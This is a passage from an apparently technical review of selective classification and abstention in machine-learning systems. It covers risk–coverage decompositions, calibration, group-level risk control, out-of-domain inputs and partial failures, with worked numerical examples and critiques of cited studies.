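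A and B differ in the share of supported cases they refuse, which is zero for A and 100/900, or 11%, for B. This share should also be reported separately for the hard stratum, where it is 100% for B. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) suggests that in socially sensitive applications, making no predictions for a poorly served subpopulation can be an alternative to making harmful ones. This may sometimes be the right policy, but a separate count of refusals is needed to show what people in that subpopulation lose under it.

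### Why the gap to perfect ordering is hard to divide

Rabanser and Papernot try to divide the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the perfect-ordering curve into its sources. They treat two classes, 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability that class 1 is correct given the evidence x, and let ηₕ(x) be the probability that the classifier's own answer is correct. At coverage c, let A be the set of cases that the score accepts and A* the same share of cases with the highest ηₕ. Their three main terms are:

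noise = average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over A

approximation = average of |ηₕ − η| over A

ranking = (average of ηₕ over A*) − (average of ηₕ over A)

The noise term is the error rate of the best possible classifier on the accepted cases. The approximation term is meant to measure how far the actual classifier falls short of the best one, and the ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. Under the theorem, the gap in the population is at most the sum of these three terms. For a finite test set, Rabanser and Papernot add terms for sampling noise, imperfect training and changes in the population.

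The approximation term does not measure what it is meant to. If class 1 has probability 0 on every accepted case and the classifier correctly predicts class 0, then η = 0 and ηₕ = 1. The term is then 1, its largest possible value, even though the classifier makes no errors. Whenever the classifier predicts class 1, ηₕ equals η and the term is 0, however poor the prediction.

The bound itself can also fail. If class 1 has probability 0.4 on every input and the classifier always predicts class 1, accuracy is 0.4 at every coverage. Perfect ordering would give an accuracy of 1 at 40% coverage, so the gap there is 0.6. The noise term is 0.4 and the other two terms are zero, so their sum is smaller than the gap.

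Redefining approximation as the shortfall from the best possible classifier, max(η, 1 − η) − ηₕ, averaged over A, repairs the bound. Noise and approximation then add up to the average of 1 − ηₕ over A, which is the selective risk. The gap never exceeds the selective risk, because perfect-ordering accuracy is at most 1. Noise and approximation therefore bound the gap without the ranking term, and the sum does not isolate ranking error.

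There is an exact division into two parts, which appears as an intermediate line in the detailed proof:

gap = [perfect-ordering accuracy − average of ηₕ over A*] + [average of ηₕ over A* − average of ηₕ over A]

A better ordering of the same answers, based on the same evidence, could recover the amount in the second bracket but not the amount in the first.

For example, suppose 60% of films are routine and the classifier gets them all right. Another 20% are hard but supported, and it gets half of them right. The last 20% are noisy, meaning that the evidence makes either answer equally likely. The score ranks the routine films first, then the hard ones in no useful order, then the noisy ones. At a coverage of 0.8, the system answers 80 of every 100 films and gets 70 right, an accuracy of 87.5%. An ideal score would accept the 70 routine and hard films that the classifier gets right and 10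 noisy ones, for an expected accuracy of 75/80, or 93.75%. Perfect ordering would give 100%. A better score could therefore recover at most 6.25 of the 12.5 points between the system and perfect ordering. The repaired version of the theorem gives 0 for noise, 12.5 for approximation and 6.25 for ranking. The total of 18.75 exceeds the gap because some errors are counted twice.

For a hard but supported input, the evidence fully settles the answer, so ηₕ is either 0 or 1. If every input were like this, the first bracket in the exact division would be zero and the whole gap would be ranking error. Closing the gap could still be hard. With two classes, a score that always identified wrong answers would also reveal the right ones, so it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

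### Experiments on noise and capacity

Rabanser and Papernot ran experiments to show the effect of each source. In a synthetic task with two interlocking crescents of points, they spread the crescents further into each other, and the accuracy–coverage curve fell. The noise in this task is irreducible by construction because points of both classes occupy the same places.

Their evidence from photographs is less clear. They used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two standard photograph collections relabelled by human annotators, and selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. Noisier subsets had lower curves. They interpret this as the effect of irreducible noise, but annotators also disagree about some images because they didn't look carefully enough. The noisiest subsets probably mix ambiguous images with hard but supported ones, and these labels cannot separate the two.

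The same problem affects their test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the area between the measured and perfect-ordering curves was 0.107 on the full set. It was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest, as judged by agreement between people and language models. Rabanser and Papernot again attribute the difference to intrinsic noise. But exam questions normally have an answer that an expert can establish, so hard but supported questions, along with some wrong reference labels, more plausibly explain much of it.

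To study the classifier's limits, researchers compared a small neural network with two larger ones on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on photographs of 196 types of car. The larger networks came closer to perfect ordering. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern when it grew from 4 to 12 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, and the area fell from 0.107 to 0.082. A larger model changes both the answers and the confidence scores, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

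### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of right answers, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration that only rescales the scores keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the curve unchanged, as squaring positive scores would. It still helps users of Chow's rule, who need a true probability of error to find the right point on the curve.

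A function that maps several scores to one value creates ties, which can make the curve worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within an interval the same value, which removes the thresholds inside that interval.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, it never changes the order of the cases. With three, it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another:

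| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second case | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Two cases change places if the temperature at which they tie lies anywhere between 1 and the chosen T. Many pairs could meet that condition, so the paper is wrong to infer that such swaps are extremely rare from the fact that two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. There is better evidence from experiments on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling made three networks better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged.

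Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples, reduced it slightly. Both methods also change the classifier, so this comparison does not prove that better ranking caused the improvement.

A more direct test is whether another model can predict the classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a larger network's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network gained a clear advantage over the ordinary and temperature-scaled scores during training, but little over the average of five networks or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, only the average of five consistently kept that advantage small. The advantage is measured in squared error, so it reflects calibration as well as ranking. The absence of an advantage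 also does not prove that an ordering is ideal, since a different error predictor might do better.

Calibrating each group separately can change how cases from different groups rank against each other, while applying one increasing function to everyone cannot. Suppose a score of 0.9 corresponds to 99% accuracy for patients with a chest tube and 70% for patients without one. A single function would give both the same new score, but separate calibration would rank the patients without a tube lower.

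### When abstention widens the differences between groups

Jones and colleagues tested whether abstention helps all groups equally. They used five datasets on which earlier work had found that models rely on misleading attributes, such as gender when classifying hair colour or the background when classifying birds. Each combination of correct label and misleading attribute formed a group. The networks did not receive group labels in training or in use, and they abstained when their confidence in the predicted class was low.

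Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, often gained little or nothing. Its accuracy fell on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the X-rays, the bird photographs and a set of online comments. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when overall coverage dropped to 50%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

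The explanation depends on what Jones and colleagues call the margin, which is the confidence when an answer is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. A system with threshold τ is right on cases with a margin of at least τ, wrong on those at or below −τ, and abstains in between. If the margins in a group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, raising τ from 0 to 1 increases accuracy on the answered cases from 84% to 96%. With a mean of −0.25 and the same standard deviation, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because the most confident answers in that group are mostly wrong.

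They prove that if the margins follow a symmetric, left-log-concave distribution, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises when it starts at 50% or above, and never rises when it starts below 50%. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, as it is for normal distributions. CelebA's worst group started below 50%, which is consistent with the result. But the worst groups in the X-rays and bird photographs started above 50% and had asymmetric margins, so the result does not explain why their accuracy rose and then fell.

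Jones and colleagues checked whether the networks favoured groups that were already accurate by comparing them with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them at random across groups. The networks did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, made accuracy at full coverage more equal across groups. Abstention then consistently improved the worst group, at a rate comparable to the reference's, with small shortfalls on the X-rays and the birds. The method needs group labels during training, which are not always available.

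The researchers chose datasets with known misleading attributes, so their results show how badly abstention can treat a group, but not how often it does so. They studied accuracy and left the fairness of different coverages to future work. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. When estimates for a small subgroup are uncertain, the paper's method makes that subgroup's predictions consistent with the broader subgroups that contain it. The method abstains only when the evidence rules out every deterministic prediction, so it does not refuse a supported case merely because its subgroup is small.

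### Capping the risk for each group

A cap on average selective risk allows a high risk in a small group if the risk elsewhere is low. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026, preprint) sets separate thresholds for nested groups of questions. The method computes a binomial bound for each group and divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups. It tries the threshold for the most specific group first and, if the question does not pass, tries the thresholds for broader groups.

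They tested it on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a risk cap of 10%. The results are averages over 500 random divisions into calibration and test questions:

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Risk, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Risk, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
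| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With group thresholds, the measured risk for Qwen and Llama never exceeded 10% in the 500 trials. With a single threshold, Qwen's measured risk exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, although the intended failure rate was 5%. The way the threshold was chosen and chance variation in the measured risk are more likely causes than the one Salem and colleagues give. They tried 100 thresholds and used the most lenient one that passed, without correcting for the number tried, and each test half had only about 500 answers. They attribute the excess to the small calibration set, which makes the binomial bound loose, but a loose bound should make the system abstain more. The group thresholds involve a similar uncorrected search, but their very low coverage leaves a wide safety margin.

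Salem and colleagues grouped questions as easy, medium or hard by the model's own confidence, so their hard group also doesn't correspond to hard but supported cases as defined here. A supported question that the model confidently gets wrong would count as easy. They repeated one experiment with difficulty estimated by a different model, and a single threshold still failed when the mix of groups changed, which makes that result more convincing. But another model's confidence can't establish whether the evidence settles the answer either.

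*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), also a preprint, groups cases by how well someone can locate an extracted value in the source document, a property closer to support. If a value matches several places equally well, the method divides its support score by the number of matches. The main test used 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49.0% of the values were correct. For each of three support groups, Gurram tested up to 15 thresholds against a risk cap of 10%, with a correction for multiple testing.

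Treating every value as independent gave a coverage of 17.1% and a risk of 6.8%. But errors on the same receipt tend to occur together, so the data contain only about half as much evidence as the same number of independent values would. Correcting for this reduced coverage to 14.0%. A stricter guarantee on the average error rate per receipt reduced it to 6.0%.

Grouping by support gave more coverage than a single threshold on these receipts, but not when other models read the same documents. On more accurate data, a single threshold did better. According to Gurram, grouping helps when the pooled cases are too error-prone to certify but one group among them is not. When a single threshold can already meet the cap, dividing the data mainly leaves less evidence for each group. For example, certifying a risk below 1% at 95% overall confidence takes 299 error-free answers with a single threshold,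 but 459 in each group with five groups.

If no threshold brings a group's risk below the cap, the system has to refuse everyone in that group. This could happen to CelebA's worst group, because stricter thresholds made answers for that group less accurate. A cap on each group's risk can therefore turn a difference in risk into a difference in coverage, so readers need the risk and coverage for every group.

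A separate threshold also requires the group to be identified before the system answers. Patients without a chest tube could have their own threshold, but patients with an effusion and no tube could not, because the effusion is what the system has to detect. Suppose 1,000 patients have no tube and 50 of them have an effusion. A system that answers every case, misses 30 effusions and makes no other errors has a selective risk of 3% in this group. It meets a 5% cap while missing 60% of the effusions. Test data with reliable labels can reveal this failure, but correcting it requires a better classifier or a confidence score that is low for the missed effusions.

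## Inputs from outside the intended domain

A classifier in use also receives inputs that its developers never meant it to handle. A network that detects fluid around the lung in adult chest X-rays may receive a child's chest X-ray or a misfiled X-ray of a hand. A test on adult chest X-rays cannot show how the system will handle these out-of-domain inputs. The risk–coverage curve in real use depends on how the system handles them and how often they arrive.

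### Inputs with and without a right answer

The child's film has a right answer among the two classes, because there is either fluid around the lung or not, but the hand film has none because it does not show a lung. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction with a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. A photograph of a kind of ape missing from the training data still has the right answer "ape", but photographs of a meerkat or a house number have none.

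Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer to the child's film has a loss of 0 or 1, while any answer to the hand film has a loss of 1. Abstaining on the hand film gives up nothing, but abstaining on the child's film may give up a correct answer. A hospital might still count every answer about a child as an error, because nobody has checked the system on children. If the system answers 100 children's films and gets 80 right, that rule raises the error count from 20 to 100, so the testers should decide whether to use it before they see the results.

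### The share of out-of-domain inputs

Suppose System D answers 70% of in-domain cases and gets 3% of those answers wrong. It also answers 20% of out-of-domain inputs, always wrongly. The overall figures in the table weight the two groups by their shares of all inputs, as with routine and hard cases. The table also includes System E, which gets more of its in-domain answers wrong (5%) but answers only 5% of out-of-domain inputs.

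| Out-of-domain share | Coverage, D | Selective risk, D | Coverage, E | Selective risk, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.0% | 0.70 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 6.0% | 0.635 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 24.6% | 0.375 | 11.3% |

D's selective risk rises eightfold from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the two systems swap rank, although neither system changes. D meets a 5% cap on selective risk only while out-of-domain inputs make up less than about 7% of the total. A guarantee based only on in-domain calibration cases does not cover this increase in risk, however many cases are used.

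The increase is smaller if the classifier answers some out-of-domain inputs correctly. If half of D's out-of-domain answers were right, its selective risk would be 4.4% at a share of 10% and 13.4% at a share of 50%.

### Question answering across domains

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang ran what they believed to be the first study of abstention under a change of domain in language processing. They trained BERT, a language model, on SQuAD, a dataset in which each question's answer is a stretch of text in an accompanying passage. They then tested it on a mix of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included news articles, trivia and web search results. Every question had an answer in its passage, so even the out-of-domain questions had right answers. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18%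 to 48% of those from the other datasets.

The simplest confidence score was the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. This score was lower on average for out-of-domain questions, but not low enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Among answers with a score of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so it accepts too many wrong answers to out-of-domain questions.

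Kamath and colleagues tried to correct this with a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first one's answer is right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They assumed that a developer could not foresee which of the five datasets would appear in the test but had 2,000 questions from one of the other four. They trained the calibrator on these and 2,000 SQuAD questions. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of known and unknown datasets.

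| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the known out-of-domain questions added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known out-of-domain questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

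The full calibrator raised coverage by about 8 percentage points at either accuracy. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD questions achieved more than 5 of those 8 points, so most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all. A score that averaged 30 runs of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off, required more computation but did about as well without a calibrator, reaching 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy. Combining the two methods gave 60.0%.

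The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when the test questions all came from a single dataset, whether SQuAD or another. The model's own probability therefore ranked cases reasonably well within one domain but was less reliable for comparing cases across domains. Passage length, which Kamath and colleagues note differs greatly between datasets, helped with that comparison. Removing it from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

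A developer can expect a calibrator to help less when the known questions used to train it differ greatly from those that arrive later. Training on trivia questions helped with web search questions and vice versa, but no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When samples from the new domain were available, using them to train the answering model worked better than using them to train a calibrator.

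The scoring counted some correct answers as errors because it required an exact match with a reference answer. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident mistakes on trivia questions and found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly longer or shorter versions of the right answer. On HotpotQA the figure was 34%. The true selective risk on these datasets was probably lower than reported, especially among the most confident answers.

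### Rejecting likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A system has reason to abstain when its classifier may be wrong about a familiar case or when the input may not belong to any class. Researchers call the combined problem "selective classification with out-of-distribution detection".

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, set a limit on the share of all inputs that the system may reject. Within that limit, they minimise a weighted sum of two probabilities: that the system answers an in-domain case wrongly, and that it answers an out-of-domain input at all. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead require a minimum in-domain coverage t and minimise:

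(1 − w)rᵢₙ + wcₒᵤₜ

Here rᵢₙ is the selective risk on in-domain cases and cₒᵤₜ is the share of out-of-domain inputs that the system answers. The user chooses the weight w between 0 and 1. At w = 0 only errors on in-domain cases count, and at w = 1 only answers to out-of-domain inputs count. At w = 0.5, an extra percentage point of in-domain selective risk is as bad as answering an extra percentage point of the out-of-domain inputs.

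Franc and colleagues prove that for w below 1 the best system answers when the following score is below a threshold:

s(x) = r(x) + [wt/(1 − w)]g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected loss of the classifier's answer if the input is in-domain, and g(x) is the density of out-of-domain inputs at x divided by the density of in-domain ones. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form, which reduces to Chow's rule when out-of-domain inputs carry no cost. With w = 0.5 and t = 0.8, g(x) has a weight of 0.8, and three X-rays might have these scores:

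| Film | r(x) | g(x) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear adult chest film | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Adult chest film with a faint shadow | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Film of a hand | 0.02 | 5 | 4.02 |

With a threshold of 0.2 on s(x), the classifier answers only on the clear chest film. No threshold on r(x) can achieve this, because the hand film and the clear chest film have the same r(x). No threshold on g(x) can either, because none can separate the two adult chest films.

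A network that has no class for hands can still assign a hand to one of its classes with high probability, because it divides a total probability of 1 among them. The result shows which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any fixed threshold on the highest class probability, there is a population in which that threshold gives different decisions from the best abstention rule.

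Estimating g(x) requires some knowledge of the out-of-domain inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns from in-domain data alone can guarantee coming close to the best system for every possible out-of-domain population. Adult chest films, for example, don't show whether later inputs will include children's films, hands or something else. Franc and colleagues therefore record unlabelled inputs from real use, train a second classifier to distinguish them from the in-domain training cases, and use its output to estimate g(x). In their experiments, this method outperformed existing detectors and an earlier way of combining two scores. It needs no labels for the recorded inputs, but it can only learn about the kinds of out-of-domain input that appear among them.

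A user needs to know the out-of-domain share of all inputs, π, to choose w. This share is usually unknown, and Franc and colleagues count it as an advantage that their formulation doesn't involve π. If every wrong answer is equally bad and the system answers exactly a share t of in-domain cases, it gives (1 − π)trᵢₙ + πcₒᵤₜ wrong answers per input. Matching this to the weighted sum makes the weight on g(x) equal to π/(1 − π), so any choice of w implies an assumption about π. The weight is 1/9 when a tenth of inputs are out of domain and 1 when half are.

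### One curve or separate measures

Jaeger and colleagues argue for evaluating every confidence score with a single risk–coverage curve over all failures, summarised by AURC, because abstention is meant to prevent wrong answers, whatever their cause. Tests of out-of-distribution detectors usually check only whether the detector can tell that an input came from outside the training population. Such a test penalises a detector for accepting an unfamiliar ape that the classifier labels correctly, and rewards it for accepting a familiar bear that the classifier labels as an ape. "Unfamiliar" is also hard to define when a photograph differs only slightly from the training data.

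One study compared scores from several research fields that had previously used separate tests. The data included tissue samples, photographs from wildlife cameras, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and classes missing from training. The simplest score, the highest class probability, performed best overall. This suggests that many specialised scores had looked good only because researchers tested them on one kind of failure. The result is consistent with the theory above, which compares single scores with an ideal combination of two.

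*MOOD* (2026), a preprint benchmark of models that predict the properties of materials, provides further evidence that an unfamiliar input and a failure are different things. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng kept certain groups of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, out of training and tested whether 15 detectors could recognise them as unfamiliar. The tests covered 264 combinations of four kinds of neural network, five properties and up to 15 ways of dividing the materials. Every detector's average AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar materials was between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

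In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks predicted the unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones, so rejecting them would not have reduced the average error. In the other 153, distance-based and density-based detectors worked better when the error increased more on the unfamiliar materials. Abstaining on the inputs a detector marked as most unusual removed large errors somewhat more often than abstaining at random, but on average it achieved only 14% to 37% of the improvement possible with a perfect ordering, depending on the detector.

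Better detectors could help with only some of the properties. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal representations, using labels that marked which materials were unfamiliar. These classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.60 for two of the five properties but stayed at chance for the other three. For those three, the representations apparently did not retain the information a detector would need. The networks predict a number instead of a class, so these results may not carry over to classifiers.

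The evidence supports judging a score by failures instead of unfamiliarity, but that doesn't make one curve enough. A single curve or AURC is computed for a particular mix of inputs. The better system at one mix can be the worse one at another, as with Systems D and E, and an average over both groups would not reveal why. Jaeger and colleagues themselves depart from the single curve when they test on new classes, leaving out in-domain errors so that these do not obscure how well a score rejects the new classes. For System D with a tenth of inputs out of domain, this would lower the reported selective risk from 6.0% to 3.2%.

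Separate measures avoid this problem. Franc and colleagues report in-domain coverage, in-domain selective risk and the share of out-of-domain inputs answered. If the out-of-domain inputs have no right answer, these three numbers are enough to calculate the selective risk for any mix of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. If some do have right answers, the calculation also requires the selective risk on them. A single combined curve is not enough to recover these numbers. The separate measures should therefore come first, and a combined curve is useful once the report states what share of inputs it assumes are out of domain. Both require knowing which test cases are out of domain, which is not always possible.

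### Malware from unknown groups

A study of malware shows how much a combined figure can leave out. The preprint *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a system that assigns malware to the hacking group that probably produced it. Each known group has its own classifiers, which the system tries in order of reliability. It attributes the sample to the first group whose classifier accepts it, and abstains if none does. If the sample comes from a group missing from the training data, any attribution is wrong.

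The hardest test included 12 known groups and 60 unknown groups, with 87% of the samples coming from the unknown groups, according to the paper. The system abstained on 94% of the samples from unknown groups and answered 70% of those from known groups. Williams and colleagues report a "selective accuracy" of 95% on the samples the system classified, which suggests that one attribution in 20 was wrong.

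The sample counts imply a much higher error rate. The test set had 904 samples from known groups and 5,615 from unknown ones. The system therefore made about 630 attributions for known groups, nearly all correct, and about 340 for unknown groups, all wrong. About 36% of its attributions were wrong. The reported 95% fits the counts only if each correct abstention on an unknown group counts as a right answer. The same calculation for the other two tests gives:

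| Groups in training | Share of test samples from unknown groups | Unknown samples answered | Reported selective accuracy | Attributions that were wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% | 6% | 96% | about 6% |
| 20 | 42% | 8% | 95% | about 9% |
| 12 | 87% | 6% | 95% | about 36% |

The calculated figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The system rejected unknown groups about equally well in all three tests, so the rise in wrong attributions comes mainly from the larger share of unknown samples. An analyst who acts on attributions would notice this increase, but the reported selective accuracy barely changes.

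Rejection rates also differ between unknown groups, which an average does not show. In a separate experiment with 12 groups, Williams and colleagues removed one group at a time from training. The system rejected 88% of the removed group's samples on average, but only 53% for the Gorgon Group, and it attributed many of the rest to APT28. The Gorgon Group is thought to operate from Pakistan and APT28 from Russia, so an analyst could attribute an attack to the wrong country. A version of the system tuned to answer more often rejected 45% on average and none of the samples from the Equation Group, another of the removed groups. A rejection rate measured on one set of unknown groups may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for a new group.

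### Visual questions from new sources

Developers can also try to make the confidence score less dependent on the domain. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tried this in the preprint *SIEVES* with models that answer questions about images. The answering model zooms in on part of the image before it answers. A smaller model then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the enlarged part contains the relevant detail, and whether the answer agrees with what that part shows. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these estimates. The idea is that checking an answer against visible evidence should also work on unfamiliar images, while a score trained only on whether answers were right may rely on patterns specific to its training data.

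The SIEVES scoring model was trained on the answers of one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and tested on five benchmarks from other sources. It was also applied without further training to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the coverage of SIEVES with that of a score trained only to predict correctness, when both could use the enlarged images.

| Benchmark | Risk cap | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, correctness only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
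|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (fine detail) | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (high-resolution photographs) | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

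SIEVES had the higher coverage in every comparison, but coverage was often still very low. With o3 on VizWiz, the system could answer fewer than one question in eight even when up to a fifth of its answers were allowed to be wrong. The researchers chose the risk cap for each benchmark after seeing the results, taking the lowest cap at which some method reached 10% coverage. Coverage at fixed risk also assumes that the right threshold for each benchmark can be found, which requires labelled questions from the new domain.

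In a further test with o3 that was closer to real use, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a threshold on held-out questions like those in training and applied it unchanged to all five benchmarks. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and an abstention earned 0. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the correctness-only score.

If the same model had answered every question, its score per question would have been three times its accuracy, minus 2. The reported accuracies give an average of about 7.5 points per 100 questions, which is below SIEVES but above the correctness-only score. Answering everything would have beaten SIEVES on three of the five benchmarks. On V* Bench, where o3 was right 86% of the time, it would have scored about 58 points, against about 16 for SIEVES. The ranking of answers carried over to new domains better than the threshold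 did, and the old threshold made the system abstain far too often on the easier benchmarks.

### Questions without a determinate answer

A question can also look familiar but have no right answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions to SQuAD that resemble the others but cannot be answered from the passage. Kamath and colleagues tested whether a low confidence score could identify them. With the best threshold, their calibrator scored 54.0% and the model's own probability 53.1%, only slightly better than the 48.9% from always giving the most common response. Training the answering model on unanswerable questions also did not noticeably improve abstention under a change of domain. Detecting unanswerable questions therefore seems to be a different task from predicting which answers are likely to be wrong.

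*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention. The questions may have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or ask about facts that have since changed. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

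One possible explanation is that the models can detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, yet often fail to abstain when it has none. If so, a separate score computed from this internal signal could be used to reject some unanswerable questions without retraining the model. The effect on selective risk would still depend on how often users ask such questions, which a benchmark that deliberately collects them cannot measure.

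## Partial failures

Many failures affect only part of a case. A photograph may show half a bird, one of a system's programs may stop working, or a report may contain one false claim among five. Before drawing a risk–coverage curve, someone has to decide how much such a failure counts. A system can also respond by withholding only the doubtful part of its answer.

### Failures in the input, the system and the output

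Part of the input can be missing or degraded. For *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,253 photographs of birds for which volunteers on a wildlife website could agree on the genus but not the species, because something blocked the view, the picture was poor, or only the bird's song could identify the species. A classifier's confidence score should fall on such photographs, because the classifier receives the degraded image, but it hardly did. On a scale where 50% is chance, 16 models scored between 39% and 53% at separating these photographs from 31,885 identifiable ones, and 15 of them scored below 50%. The models also named the right species in at most 17% of the identifiable photographs, so low confidence was warranted on most of those too.

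One component of a system can fail while the others work. Many language models use retrieval-augmented generation, answering from documents that a separate search program retrieves. If the search finds nothing relevant, a score that compares the answer with the documents will be low. If it finds a page about another person with the same name, the model may copy facts accurately from the wrong page, and the score will be high. A stuck sensor that repeats a plausible reading causes the same problem. A confidence score can reflect a failed component only if the failure changes the score's inputs, and even then a low score does not show which component failed.

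A test can also hide a failed component. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer* splits a scientific claim into conditions, checks each one against evidence, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Its accuracy on the SciFact claims was about 40%. With the evidence check switched off, accuracy rose to 100% and AURC fell to zero. The paper calls this improvement illusory because the system was giving a default answer every time. A constant answer can score 100% only if every scored claim has the same reference label, so these claims could not show whether the check was working. On a set of biomedical questions, the same change cut accuracy from 35% to 17.5% with one of the two language models tested and from 37.5% to 17.5% with the other.

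A single score for a whole output may not reflect an error in part of it. The same system bases its confidence on the essential condition with the most decisive evidence for or against it. If the values for three conditions are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, the confidence is 0.95, although two of the conditions have almost no evidence. Using the lowest value would reduce the confidence to 0.05, and a separate score for each condition would also show which ones have little evidence.

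### The loss for a partly wrong answer

Suppose System F accepts 100 reports with five claims each. Of these, 80 are wholly right, 15 have one wrong claim and 5 are wholly wrong. System G accepts the same number, of which 90 are wholly right and 10 are wholly wrong. Their selective risk depends on the scoring rule:

| What counts as a loss | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong claim makes the report a failure | 20% | 10% |
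| The share of claims that are wrong | 8% | 10% |
| Only a wholly wrong report is a failure | 5% | 10% |

The middle row uses a graded loss, which can take values between 0 and 1. The formulas for selective and generalised risk stay the same, and Traub and colleagues define both for any error function.

G is better under the strictest rule and worse under the other two. When all reports have the same number of claims, the share of wrong claims equals the share of faulty reports times the average share of wrong claims within them. That share is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 for F and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for G. G's is higher because its faulty reports, though half as common as F's, contain two and a half times as many wrong claims each. The ranking of two systems cannot reverse in this way if, for every k from one to five, one system has no more reports with at least k wrong claims than the other, and the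 loss never falls as the number of wrong claims rises.

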